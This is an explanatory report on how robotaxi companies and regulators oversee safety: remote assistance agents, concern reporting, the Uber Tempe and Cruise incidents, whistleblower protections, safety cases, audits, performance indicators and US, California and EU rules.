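| Two agents must say "No", and their mistakes are unrelated | 0.08 | 4 |
| Two agents must say "No", and a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause | 0.9 | 4 |
| Agents can only add caution | 0 | 200 |

A second agent helps a great deal, but much less if both agents see the same blurred video or misread the same badly worded question. The strictest rule prevents every illegal pass that a wrong answer would cause, but it also blocks 200 lanes needlessly. At five minutes each, these blockages would total almost 17 hours.

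Blocked traffic can be dangerous too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to drive a stalled Waymo car out of the way after a mass shooting in Austin. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* counts at least six similar incidents in which first responders had to step in.

The worst backlog of requests to remote staff so far came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at once that agents fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025)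 describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Some robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if agents treat each car separately. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. It has since begun an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if the agents can't keep up.

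Waymo had introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution", according to a statement quoted by IoT Insider. They were probably sensible when the fleet was small. But if each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 questions a minute, and requiring two agents for every answer would cut that to 70. A company therefore can't require a second confirmation for everything, especially during an emergency.

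Two remote agents should have to agree that a school bus's signals are off before a self-driving car moves, because the wait is usually short and a mistake could kill a child. Even if they agree, the car should stay stopped if its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. At a dark traffic light, the car already has a safe rule to follow, so it should usually proceed without asking. If a stopped car is blocking an ambulance, one agent's answer should be enough to move it, as long as the car detects nobody in its path.

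## Safety concerns raised by staff, riders and the public

Remote assistance agents deal only with problems for which a car requests help. Riders, cyclists, police officers and the company's own staff notice others, including some that the car handled badly without requesting help. These concerns go to the field safety program. Webb and colleagues expect the program to deal with both risks that remain after all the earlier reviews and new ones that appear only in service.

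### How a concern travels

Waymo riders can talk to the support team directly from the car, for example to report that it started to pull away while they still had one foot inside. Suppliers can also raise concerns, and anyone who works at Waymo has several ways to submit one. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo says it also listens to community groups, local governments and first responders.

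Someone first has to decide whether the concern can wait. Waymo keeps engineers on call day and night to review urgent issues, and they can stop all or part of the fleet from operating. In this case they might withdraw one vehicle model if a door sensor seemed to be at fault, or every car if the fault could be in the software.

The rider got clear, but the car could have pulled her under a wheel. Waymo rates faults by their worst plausible result, so her report should rank well above one from a rider who bruised a knee when the car braked hard, even though only the second rider was hurt.

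A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams sends the report to the right specialists and decides whether the company has to act. Webb and colleagues give the example of a carmaker recalling a model that Waymo has fitted with its own system. The committee would consider restricting those cars until a permanent repair was available. Issues that need senior management go to the Safety Board.

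Waymo's published rules for tracking an issue to closure come from a sister program, risk management, in which staff try to resolve problems before a release. They rate each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity. A risk still rated above "very low" after countermeasures becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, and someone must review and approve it. Favarò and colleagues treat missed deadlines as a sign that the program is in trouble. They don't say how long the deadlines are or whether concerns from the field also have deadlines.

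In the school bus case, the committee ordered a hotfix 38 days after the first known incident, and Waymo refused the Austin district's request to suspend service at pickup times. The authority to restrict a fleet is of little use if the people who hold it underestimate how serious a concern is.

Neither Webb and colleagues nor Favarò and colleagues describe how a person who reports a concern learns what came of it. This is a gap because someone who hears nothing back has little reason to report again. The reporter may also be the first to notice that the company has fixed the wrong thing, as the Austin district did when it told Waymo that the violations had continued after the company's letter about the update.

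### What outside reports reveal about the software

A company can also use reports from people to estimate how much its automated flagging misses. Suppose software finds 40 illegal passes of school buses in a month, and cameras outside the company's control, like those on Austin's buses, record 20. Ten events are on both lists, so the software caught half of the events the cameras recorded. If it caught half of all events, there were 80 in total and it missed 40.

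Biologists count fish in a lake in the same way, and call the method capture-recapture. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. In general,

N = (a × b) / m = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80,

where a and b are the numbers that each source found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. The two lists contain 50 different events (40 + 20 − 10), so about 30 escaped both.

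The ten reports that duplicated the software's findings are useful because the company could not estimate the total without them.

The estimate is too low if both sources tend to catch the same events. Suppose there were really 160 events. If the two sources worked independently, the software would have caught a quarter of the cameras' 20, so only five events would be on both lists. But both sources work best in daylight with the bus in plain view, so they might share ten, and the formula would give 80, half the true number. The estimate also leaves out events that neither source could ever detect. If people mostly report what the software misses, the estimate is too high.

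Small numbers add to the uncertainty. An overlap of seven instead of ten, which could easily happen by chance, would give an estimate of 114, and an overlap of 13 would give 62. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which would rise to 100 if riders gave the wrong time for two of the ten shared events and the company failed to connect them with its logs.

Waymo could make this calculation for school buses in Austin. It would need to know which of the incidents in the district's videos its own software had flagged without help. Even a rough answer would be more informative about the software than the number of flags.

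People can also complain about things that nobody has programmed the software to detect. For example, a rider can report that the car frightened a horse, even if the company has no category for incidents involving animals.

### The warning at Uber

In early 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator at the wheel to take over if the software failed. On March 13, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including the head of the self-driving unit and its vice president of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public that December.

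Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had performed poorly. He said a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated a series of near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. Fortune (2018) quotes his call for a culture "rooted in safety". He proposed putting a second operator back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

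Five days later, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

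The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and looked up again about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber's staff already knew about the first of these hazards, jaywalking. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered the hazard. The cars had a tablet that operators could use to flag odd behavior by the software. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, but the software still could not anticipate a jaywalker.

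Uber relied heavily on operators' colleagues to report rule violations. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the rest. Nobody had ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

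The operator's clean record is weak evidence of good conduct, because she no longer had a colleague in the car who could see her phone. In September and October 2017, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB regards this as the loss of a layer of protection, since a second person could have spotted the danger and reminded the first to watch the road. Uber still encouraged operators to report each other, but they now worked alone.

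The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

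Investigators later confirmed the main complaint in Miller's email, that Uber was not supervising its operators properly, but his figures are harder to confirm. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. At Miller's rate, there would have been about 14 in February. He may have included minor scrapes and damage that occurred while people were driving. An executive who compared the two counts might have dismissed the email as exaggerated.

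Uber could not have redesigned the software in the five days between Miller's email and the crash, but it could have parked the cars or put a second person in each. It did both after the crash, stopping tests on public roads the next day and resuming in December 2018 with two operators per car. It also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report a problem and ask the company to suspend testing. Waymo's account is more specific about who can act on such a request. The right to request a suspension would not have been enough in Miller's case, because his email had already gone to people who could have stopped the tests.

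### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise's failure began on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Cruise says the car then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her and seriously injuring her.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff knew and what they told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. It shows in unusual detail how a safety concern moved through the company.

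| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Night of October 2 | A contractor at the scene sees blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped, and photographs the trail |
| 2:23 a.m. | The photographs and videos are in Cruise's incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director works out from technical data that the car moved with the woman under it, and posts this in a chat channel with 77 members |
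| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and leave the company's public statement unchanged |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff brief the mayor's office without mentioning it |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA without mentioning it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Safety and engineering staff ask whether to ground the fleet, and leaders decide against it |

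More than 100 employees, including some who gave these briefings, had received the information before the first one. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that other staff learned of the dragging "on the fly", while they were showing officials the video.

Cruise planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Nobody raised it in the meeting, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise sent NHTSA a full copy that day, but its written report that afternoon left out the dragging, and a further report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission.

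Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise's leaders had fixated on news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. The firm found no evidence that staff had intended to mislead regulators, but Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that includes intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that, under a deal with prosecutors, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

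Cruise staff asked whether the cars should stay off the road until a quick fix could make them better at detecting pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall record did not justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Such crashes were indeed rare, as this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But the overall record was almost no guide to what a car would do the next time it had a person underneath it, and unless the software changed, the car might well pull over again.

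Nobody then made sure the issue was resolved. Cruise disbanded its crisis group that evening, and the law firm found no sign that anyone at the last meeting had asked whether regulators knew about the dragging. Some employees proposed that a smaller group keep meeting, and senior staff liked the idea, but it never happened.

### Protection for people who speak up

Miller left Uber the same month he sent his email, though it is unclear whether the two were connected. Fear of losing their jobs can keep people from raising concerns even if no one has threatened them, so a reporting program needs rules against retaliation and a way to report anonymously. Webb and colleagues mention "multiple processes" for staff reports at Waymo, but don't say whether any of them is anonymous.

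Engineers can't ask the sender of an anonymous report for details, and "A car nearly hit someone near the depot last week" could refer to hundreds of trips. Anonymity also protects people poorly when only a few could have known the facts, as with the contractor who photographed the trail of blood. A confidential system avoids the first problem because the person who receives the report knows who sent it and can call back, then removes the name before passing it on.

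Since 2012, a US federal statute has barred vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report safety defects to the company or the government. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them with back pay.

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 added a financial reward for employees and contractors who give the government original information about a serious safety problem. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. To qualify, whistleblowers generally must first report the problem inside the company if it has a protected channel, with exceptions,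 including for those who reasonably fear retaliation.

These awards depend on the size of the penalty. If a Cruise employee's tip had led to NHTSA's $1.5 million fine, the employee could have received between $150,000 and $450,000. A tip that led to a prompt recall and no fine would earn nothing, even if it saved more lives. The law is therefore better suited to exposing cover-ups than to rewarding early warnings. Miller, for example, would probably have received nothing, because his warning came before the harm and concerned how Uber ran its tests.

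### What pilots report and what they leave out

Aviation has the longest experience with voluntary safety reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

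The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA also returns a dated slip as proof of receipt and publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

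The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. That is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under these conditions, but it doesn't show which condition matters most. Robotaxi companies could copy most of these conditions cheaply, particularly the receipt and the newsletter. The neutral recipient would be harder to copy, because a field safety program belongs to the company whose cars are under suspicion.

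NASA warns against using the number of reports to judge how often something happens. Because a report may prevent a penalty, a pilot has more reason to report an error that a controller probably noticed than one that nobody else saw. Robotaxi riders' reports are biased too, because riders feel every hard stop but may be looking at a phone when the car passes too close to a cyclist. Riders also can't report what a car does when it is empty, and the cars that drove into floodwater, into a fire scene and past the Austin school bus in January 2026 had no passengers. A televised crash can prompt many complaints even when the cars' driving hasn't changed.

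A low number of reports is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that little is going wrong or that staff have given up on reporting, and a target for fewer reports will probably discourage staff from reporting. Software can help a company tell which explanation is right. If the logs of test cars show 50 sudden swerves with an operator on board and the operators reported only five, the company knows that staff are not reporting most incidents. Uber could have made a similar check with its cameras. The operator in Tempe spent 34 percent of her driving time looking down, so if that trip was typical, a few minutes of video from any earlier shift would probably have shown that she was not watching the road consistently.

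## Periodic review of the safety case and outside audits

Reviewers of a safety case look for weak points in the company's reasons for believing that its cars are safe, whereas a rider's complaint or an employee's email usually concerns something that went wrong. At Waymo, those reasons largely concern its method for approving releases. Favarò and colleagues explain that the safety case first documents the method, then tests whether it is sound and whether staff follow it. A weakness in the method could affect every release the company approves with it.

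### Claims, evidence and defeaters

No single test can confirm or refute a claim as broad as "the service is acceptably safe", so a safety case divides it into narrower claims that can each be checked against evidence. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) traces the usual format to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The format pairs a claim, which would otherwise be only an assumption, with evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

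The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. A thousand clean simulation runs can support the claim that a car stops for school buses, but only if the developer also shows that the simulated buses resemble real ones.

A defeater is a reason a claim could be false or the evidence might not support it. The table breaks down the claim that a car waits for a stopped school bus until the bus turns off its signals. The breakdown is invented, because Waymo has not published its safety case, but all the defeaters except the last resemble problems that Waymo's cars or staff have had.

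| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes a school bus with active signals | Tests with recorded and simulated buses | The bus stands at an angle that hides its lights and stop arm |
| Once the car has stopped, it stays stopped | Closed-loop simulation | A feature meant to keep the car from blocking other vehicles makes it move off |
| If the car asks a remote agent, the answer is right | Agents' scores on a test about school buses | An agent answers "No" while the signals are on |
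| The company notices when a car fails | Automated searches of driving logs | The search finds the event, but nobody recognizes it as a violation |
| The permitted failure rate is low enough | Comparison with human drivers | Human drivers pass school buses so often that matching them is not good enough |

If reviewers were 95 percent sure of each sub-claim, and their doubts were unrelated, they could be only 77 percent sure that all five were true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The list may also be incomplete. For example, it does not cover a car that recognizes the bus too late to stop on a wet road.

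A reviewer could challenge the second sub-claim by asking for a list of every feature that can make a stopped car move, then having engineers test each one beside a school bus. This review might have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release. But the feature responsible had not caused the problem in earlier releases, so the same review in July would probably have found nothing.

Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language. For each criterion, it argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the company has credible evidence of meeting it. According to the 2023 account by Favarò and colleagues, the tables have a column for limitations and another for counterarguments, in which Waymo must describe alternatives and explain why it rejected them. These columns are meant to prevent the company from collecting only favorable evidence. They are useful, but Waymo can record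 only the objections that it or its reviewers have thought of, and outsiders cannot see whether those objections are serious.

Many other companies draw their safety cases as tree diagrams. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that these diagrams show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. A table has the same limitation. Favarò and colleagues themselves point out that a well-made argument does not mean the driving system is good.

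### How independent the reviewers are

At Waymo, a team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case. This team is separate from the people who own the company's evaluation methods. Internal specialists, including the method owners, then check that the team has described each method and its limits correctly. Finally, a third internal reviewer looks for bias.

This separation helps because an author who did not design a test is more likely to ask why it leaves something out, and the test's owner can correct misunderstandings. But the owner could also use the review to play down the test's limitations. The third reviewer could prevent that, although Waymo does not say who that person reports to or what happens if the reviewer objects.

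ISO 26262, the vehicle electronics standard, grades independence by how far a reviewer is from the work. The lowest levels only require a different person from the author, the next requires someone outside the author's team, and the highest requires someone outside the department. Waymo's authors are outside the teams whose methods they describe, but it is unclear whether they or the third reviewer would meet the highest level.

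In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman considers these grades inadequate because they overlook pressure from senior managers. He defines reviewers as independent if they are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. An assessor with stock options worth millions could fail this test even without pressure from managers, because a missed deadline might make the options worthless. Investors have valued Waymo at $126 billion, so a reviewer with a stake in the company could lose a lot if a launch went badly or did not happen.

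Outside assessors have incentives too, since the company they assess usually pays them and may hire them again. They also know less about the system than employees do, so an engineer can more easily satisfy them with a plausible story. Employees are probably better at finding technical defeaters, but outsiders are freer to report them, so a company needs both.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, has stricter rules for assessors. According to Koopman, its lead technical contributor, assessors must disclose conflicts of interest and show that they are competent. They cannot have worked on the engineering, and their managers must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence.

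Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that under these rules the assessor may still be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. The company audits itself, and the assessor then reviews the safety case. A company that passes receives no certificate and does not have to tell anyone.

Passing also means less than the public might expect. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Much of the text lists things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tire treads on fresh black asphalt. According to the standard's scope statement, which ANSI reproduces, its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient. ISO 5083, a complementary standard, deals more directly with designing and testing the driving system, according to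 *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*.

Koopman also asks what happens when an assessor objects. Managers may have to fix the problem before the release, or they may be free to ignore an unrecorded opinion. Waymo has not said whether a reviewer of the safety case can block a release.

### The outside audits of 2025

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance program. Waymo (2025) says the work took several months and that no other self-driving company had completed such audits. TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's work with emergency responders, as Waymo (2024) reported.

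For the safety case program, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the case. They also interviewed employees to check that staff applied these policies consistently. They concluded that the program followed all the guidance in an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structured arguments such as safety cases.

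The auditors looked at how Waymo trains its remote assistance agents and how the agents work, and spent several days at a site. They found that the program followed an industry best practice.

Both best practices come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program that says it develops its documents by sharing information among members. The one for safety cases, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), is dated October 14, about a month before Waymo's announcement. The audits took several months, so the auditors must have begun before that date, perhaps working from a draft.

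Waymo may also have influenced the criteria. In 2024 its head of safety best practices said the company had spent years informing the industry's best practices. In June 2025, four months before the consortium's document appeared, Waymo staff published guidance on assessing safety cases. Experienced developers should contribute to such documents, but if Waymo helped shape this one, it is less surprising that its program matched the criteria.

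Waymo did not publish the auditors' report, the number of interviews, the site they visited or any weaknesses they found. Waymo has agents in both the United States and the Philippines, so a visit to one center might reveal little about the others. It gave no date for repeating either audit.

One item on the Center for Auto Safety's checklist is whether a company's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. Waymo's publications do not make clear whether its safety case has. Auditors examined how Waymo manages its safety case, but the company does not say whether they also judged the case's main claims to be true.

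### What a process audit can miss

An auditor who confirms that a swimming pool's staff fill in the chlorine log every day must also test the water to know whether it is clean. The log is still worth checking, because a problem is more likely to go unnoticed at a pool without one.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), the guidance from Waymo's staff, separates two kinds of support for a claim. Procedural support means that the company has specified a process, and implementation support means that staff have applied it. The guidance scores the state of the evidence separately. For school buses, an assessor might find a written rule that every release must pass a set of bus tests, records showing that staff ran them on the latest release, and up-to-date results. The cars could still pass real buses illegally if all the test buses had the same pattern of lights.

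The remote assistance audit shows the difference. About two months after Waymo announced the result, one of its agents gave the car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. One mistake does not contradict the auditors' finding, because even well-trained people make mistakes. To judge whether the agents are accurate enough, an auditor would have to test them on many questions with known answers and count the errors.

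An outside firm could test the driving too. If it presented a school bus to one car every five minutes on a closed course, it could complete 1,500 encounters in 125 hours, or about three working weeks. If the car never passed the bus illegally, its failure rate on that course would probably be below 1 in 500. For the result to mean much on real streets, the firm would need to use several types of bus, vary the light and include some confusing traffic.

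However, the result would apply only to the release the firm had tested, whereas a sound process can remain sound through many releases. The audits are therefore better evidence about how Waymo is organized than about how its cars drive. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* praises the company for inviting the auditors in, which is fair, but then urges it to expand into as many cities as possible because the technology is "clearly ready", a conclusion the audits do not support.

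### How an SPI checks a claim continuously

A safety case that people update by hand can soon fall behind the software. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the company can no longer rely on the claim.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false even when its SPI shows no breach. For example, an SPI that counts collisions with children near school buses could stay at zero for years while cars regularly drove past the stop arms.

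Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass at most one in 2,000 stopped school buses, and the cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In four weeks the cars meet 12,000 buses, so a fleet exactly at the limit would average six illegal passes. Engineers expect the software to make one-fifth as many, or 1.2, and set the threshold at four passes in a four-week period.

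If the software performs as expected, chance alone will produce four or more passes in about 3 percent of periods, or roughly once every three school years. If it performs at the limit, the fleet will reach that threshold in 85 percent of periods. A threshold of two would catch more bad software but would raise a false alarm in about a third of periods.

The company also has to decide beforehand how it will respond to a breach. In this example, engineers look for the cause of every pass. After the fourth, the cars avoid streets with school buses at pickup and drop-off times until the engineers have shown that a fix works. Ratiu and colleagues describe possible responses ranging from driving more slowly to grounding the fleet.

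Austin's cameras recorded 14 violations by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year in August 2025 and November 5, or about five every four weeks. Austin alone would have reached the example's threshold if Waymo's count included those violations. Under a rule like the one above, Waymo would already have agreed to the restriction that it refused when the school district asked for it.

Illegal passes are a lagging indicator because each one is a failure that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the number of cars that start to roll while the stop arm is out and then stop again, gives earlier warning. If cars did this 20 times as often as they passed illegally, companies could detect a bad release much sooner. UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone.

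Some claims are hard to turn into an SPI, such as a claim about how rarely a car fails to detect pedestrians. For such claims, Schubert and colleagues want safety engineers to choose indirect measures together with experts who know how the detection software fails. A safety case may also contain too many claims for each to have its own SPI, so somebody has to choose which ones to monitor.

Waymo measures compliance with some traffic laws per encounter, which is the kind of data a safety performance indicator (SPI) needs. It has not said which actions follow automatically from a breach.

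### What passes between audits

Waymo does not disclose how often it releases software. The release with the school bus fault was in broad use for about nine weeks. If Waymo issued a new release every nine weeks, it would issue about six between yearly audits. If it issued one every two weeks, it would issue 26.

Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled in the year after the audits. Almost all of its cars had the fifth-generation system at the time of the audits, but St-Pierre reports that NHTSA's latest school bus investigation, which is limited to that system, covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's vehicles. The auditors' findings about policies may still apply to the newer vehicles, but any evidence they saw about the older system's sensors may not.

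The table compares what periodic reviews and SPIs are likely to find.

| Problem | Periodic review | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| A new release passes more school buses | Probably not until the next review | Yes, if the company counts the passes |
| Winter weather makes the cars drive worse | Only if reviewers look at data from that season | Yes, if it affects something the company measures |
| Nobody measures a dangerous behavior | Yes, if reviewers look for missing claims | No |
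| A limit is too lenient | Yes, if reviewers challenge it | No |
| Staff skip a required test | Yes, from the records | Only if it leads to worse driving |
| A monitor stops detecting violations | Yes, if reviewers test it | No, because the numbers appear to improve |

Continuous monitoring is clearly better than a yearly review at catching faults that come with a new release, because the review would usually happen far too late. Monitoring cannot replace the review, though, because the software only compares measurements with limits that people have chosen. A company could have a safety performance indicator (SPI) for every claim in its safety case and still have left out an important claim.

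### Who checks the monitors

In the school bus example, a fleet exactly at the limit had an 85 percent chance of triggering the alarm. If the monitor detected only 60 percent of illegal passes, that chance would fall to 48 percent. The company would also record fewer violations and might conclude that the software had improved.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the other indicators are working. One detects serious events that occur without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another detects new breaches that arrive before staff have finished analyzing earlier ones, a sign that the company is falling behind and needs to act at once.

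A third detects breaches that continue after a fix, as happened after Waymo's school bus update. The violation on December 1, 2025 would have triggered a strict version 11 months before NHTSA opened its investigation into the fix. The proposal is still at an early stage, and Ratiu and colleagues have not tested it on a fleet.

A meta-SPI can fail too, particularly if it uses the same data as the monitor it checks. If an illegal pass is missing from that data, neither will raise an alarm. People therefore have to test the monitoring with events they already know how to classify. For example, they could add 50 recordings of illegal passes to a week's logs. If the software flagged 45 of them, its detection rate for passes of that kind would probably be between 78 and 97 percent. The result would not apply to violations that look different from those recorded.

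An outside auditor could run a stronger test using the Austin district's videos, because Waymo did not choose which events they show. For each video, the auditor could ask when Waymo's software flagged the event, who reviewed it and what that person decided. If Waymo had learned of most violations from the district, its monitoring would need repair even if staff had followed every written policy.

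## What regulators check and when they stop a fleet

Waymo invited the auditors who examined its safety case program, and it decided how much of their work to publish. Regulators can examine a company without being invited, and some can order its cars off the road. Legal systems differ mainly in whether officials first examine a driverless car before it carries anyone or only after something has gone wrong.

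### The United States and California

The US government regulates vehicles, and the states mostly regulate their use. A carmaker certifies its own new models as meeting federal safety standards for things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA does not approve the models first. None of these standards tests how well an ADS drives, so federal law lets a company put one into service without showing NHTSA how it behaves in traffic situations such as driving near a school bus.

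Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The administration is also loosening rules written for human drivers. According to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, it has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

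For now, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Under an order it first issued in 2021, companies must report crashes that happen while an ADS is driving, the serious ones within days. The order does not cover a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. A company must also report a safety defect within five working days, counted from when the company itself decides that the defect exists. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the company refuses to conduct one. It cannot suspend driving permits because it does not issue them.

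California issues permits for self-driving vehicles. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy its vehicles. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

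Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to expose gross faults but provides little evidence about crash risk. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car as dangerous as the average driver would have an 83 percent chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15 percent chance. The DMV therefore also has to rely on other evidence. Sierra Daily News reports that the new rules add stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting.

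Few companies have reached the later permit stages. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver. Cruise had permits for driverless testing and deployment but lost both.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates paid passenger service. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a wider ODD for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento. In January, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the wider ODD (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The commission approved the plan effective August 14 (CPUC, 2026), nearly nine months after the DMV's decision, including the roughly two months Waymo took to file.

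The April rules also give police and local officials more power. Police can cite a driverless car (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). In an emergency, local officials can draw a boundary on an electronic map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). This division of work is sensible because a fire captain knows which streets the engines need, and software can reroute hundreds of cars much faster than an officer could wave them away.

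### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, regulators examine the driving system before anyone may sell it. Under Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, a national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, reviews its safety analysis and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report on their safety. National authorities can demand a fix, restrict the vehicles or withdraw them. Approval alone doesn't entitle a company to run a taxi service, because member states still decide where such services may operate.

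As adopted, the regulation allowed 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Waymo's November recalls each covered about three times that many. A low limit reduces the harm a mistaken approval can cause, but it slows the collection of evidence about rare faults.

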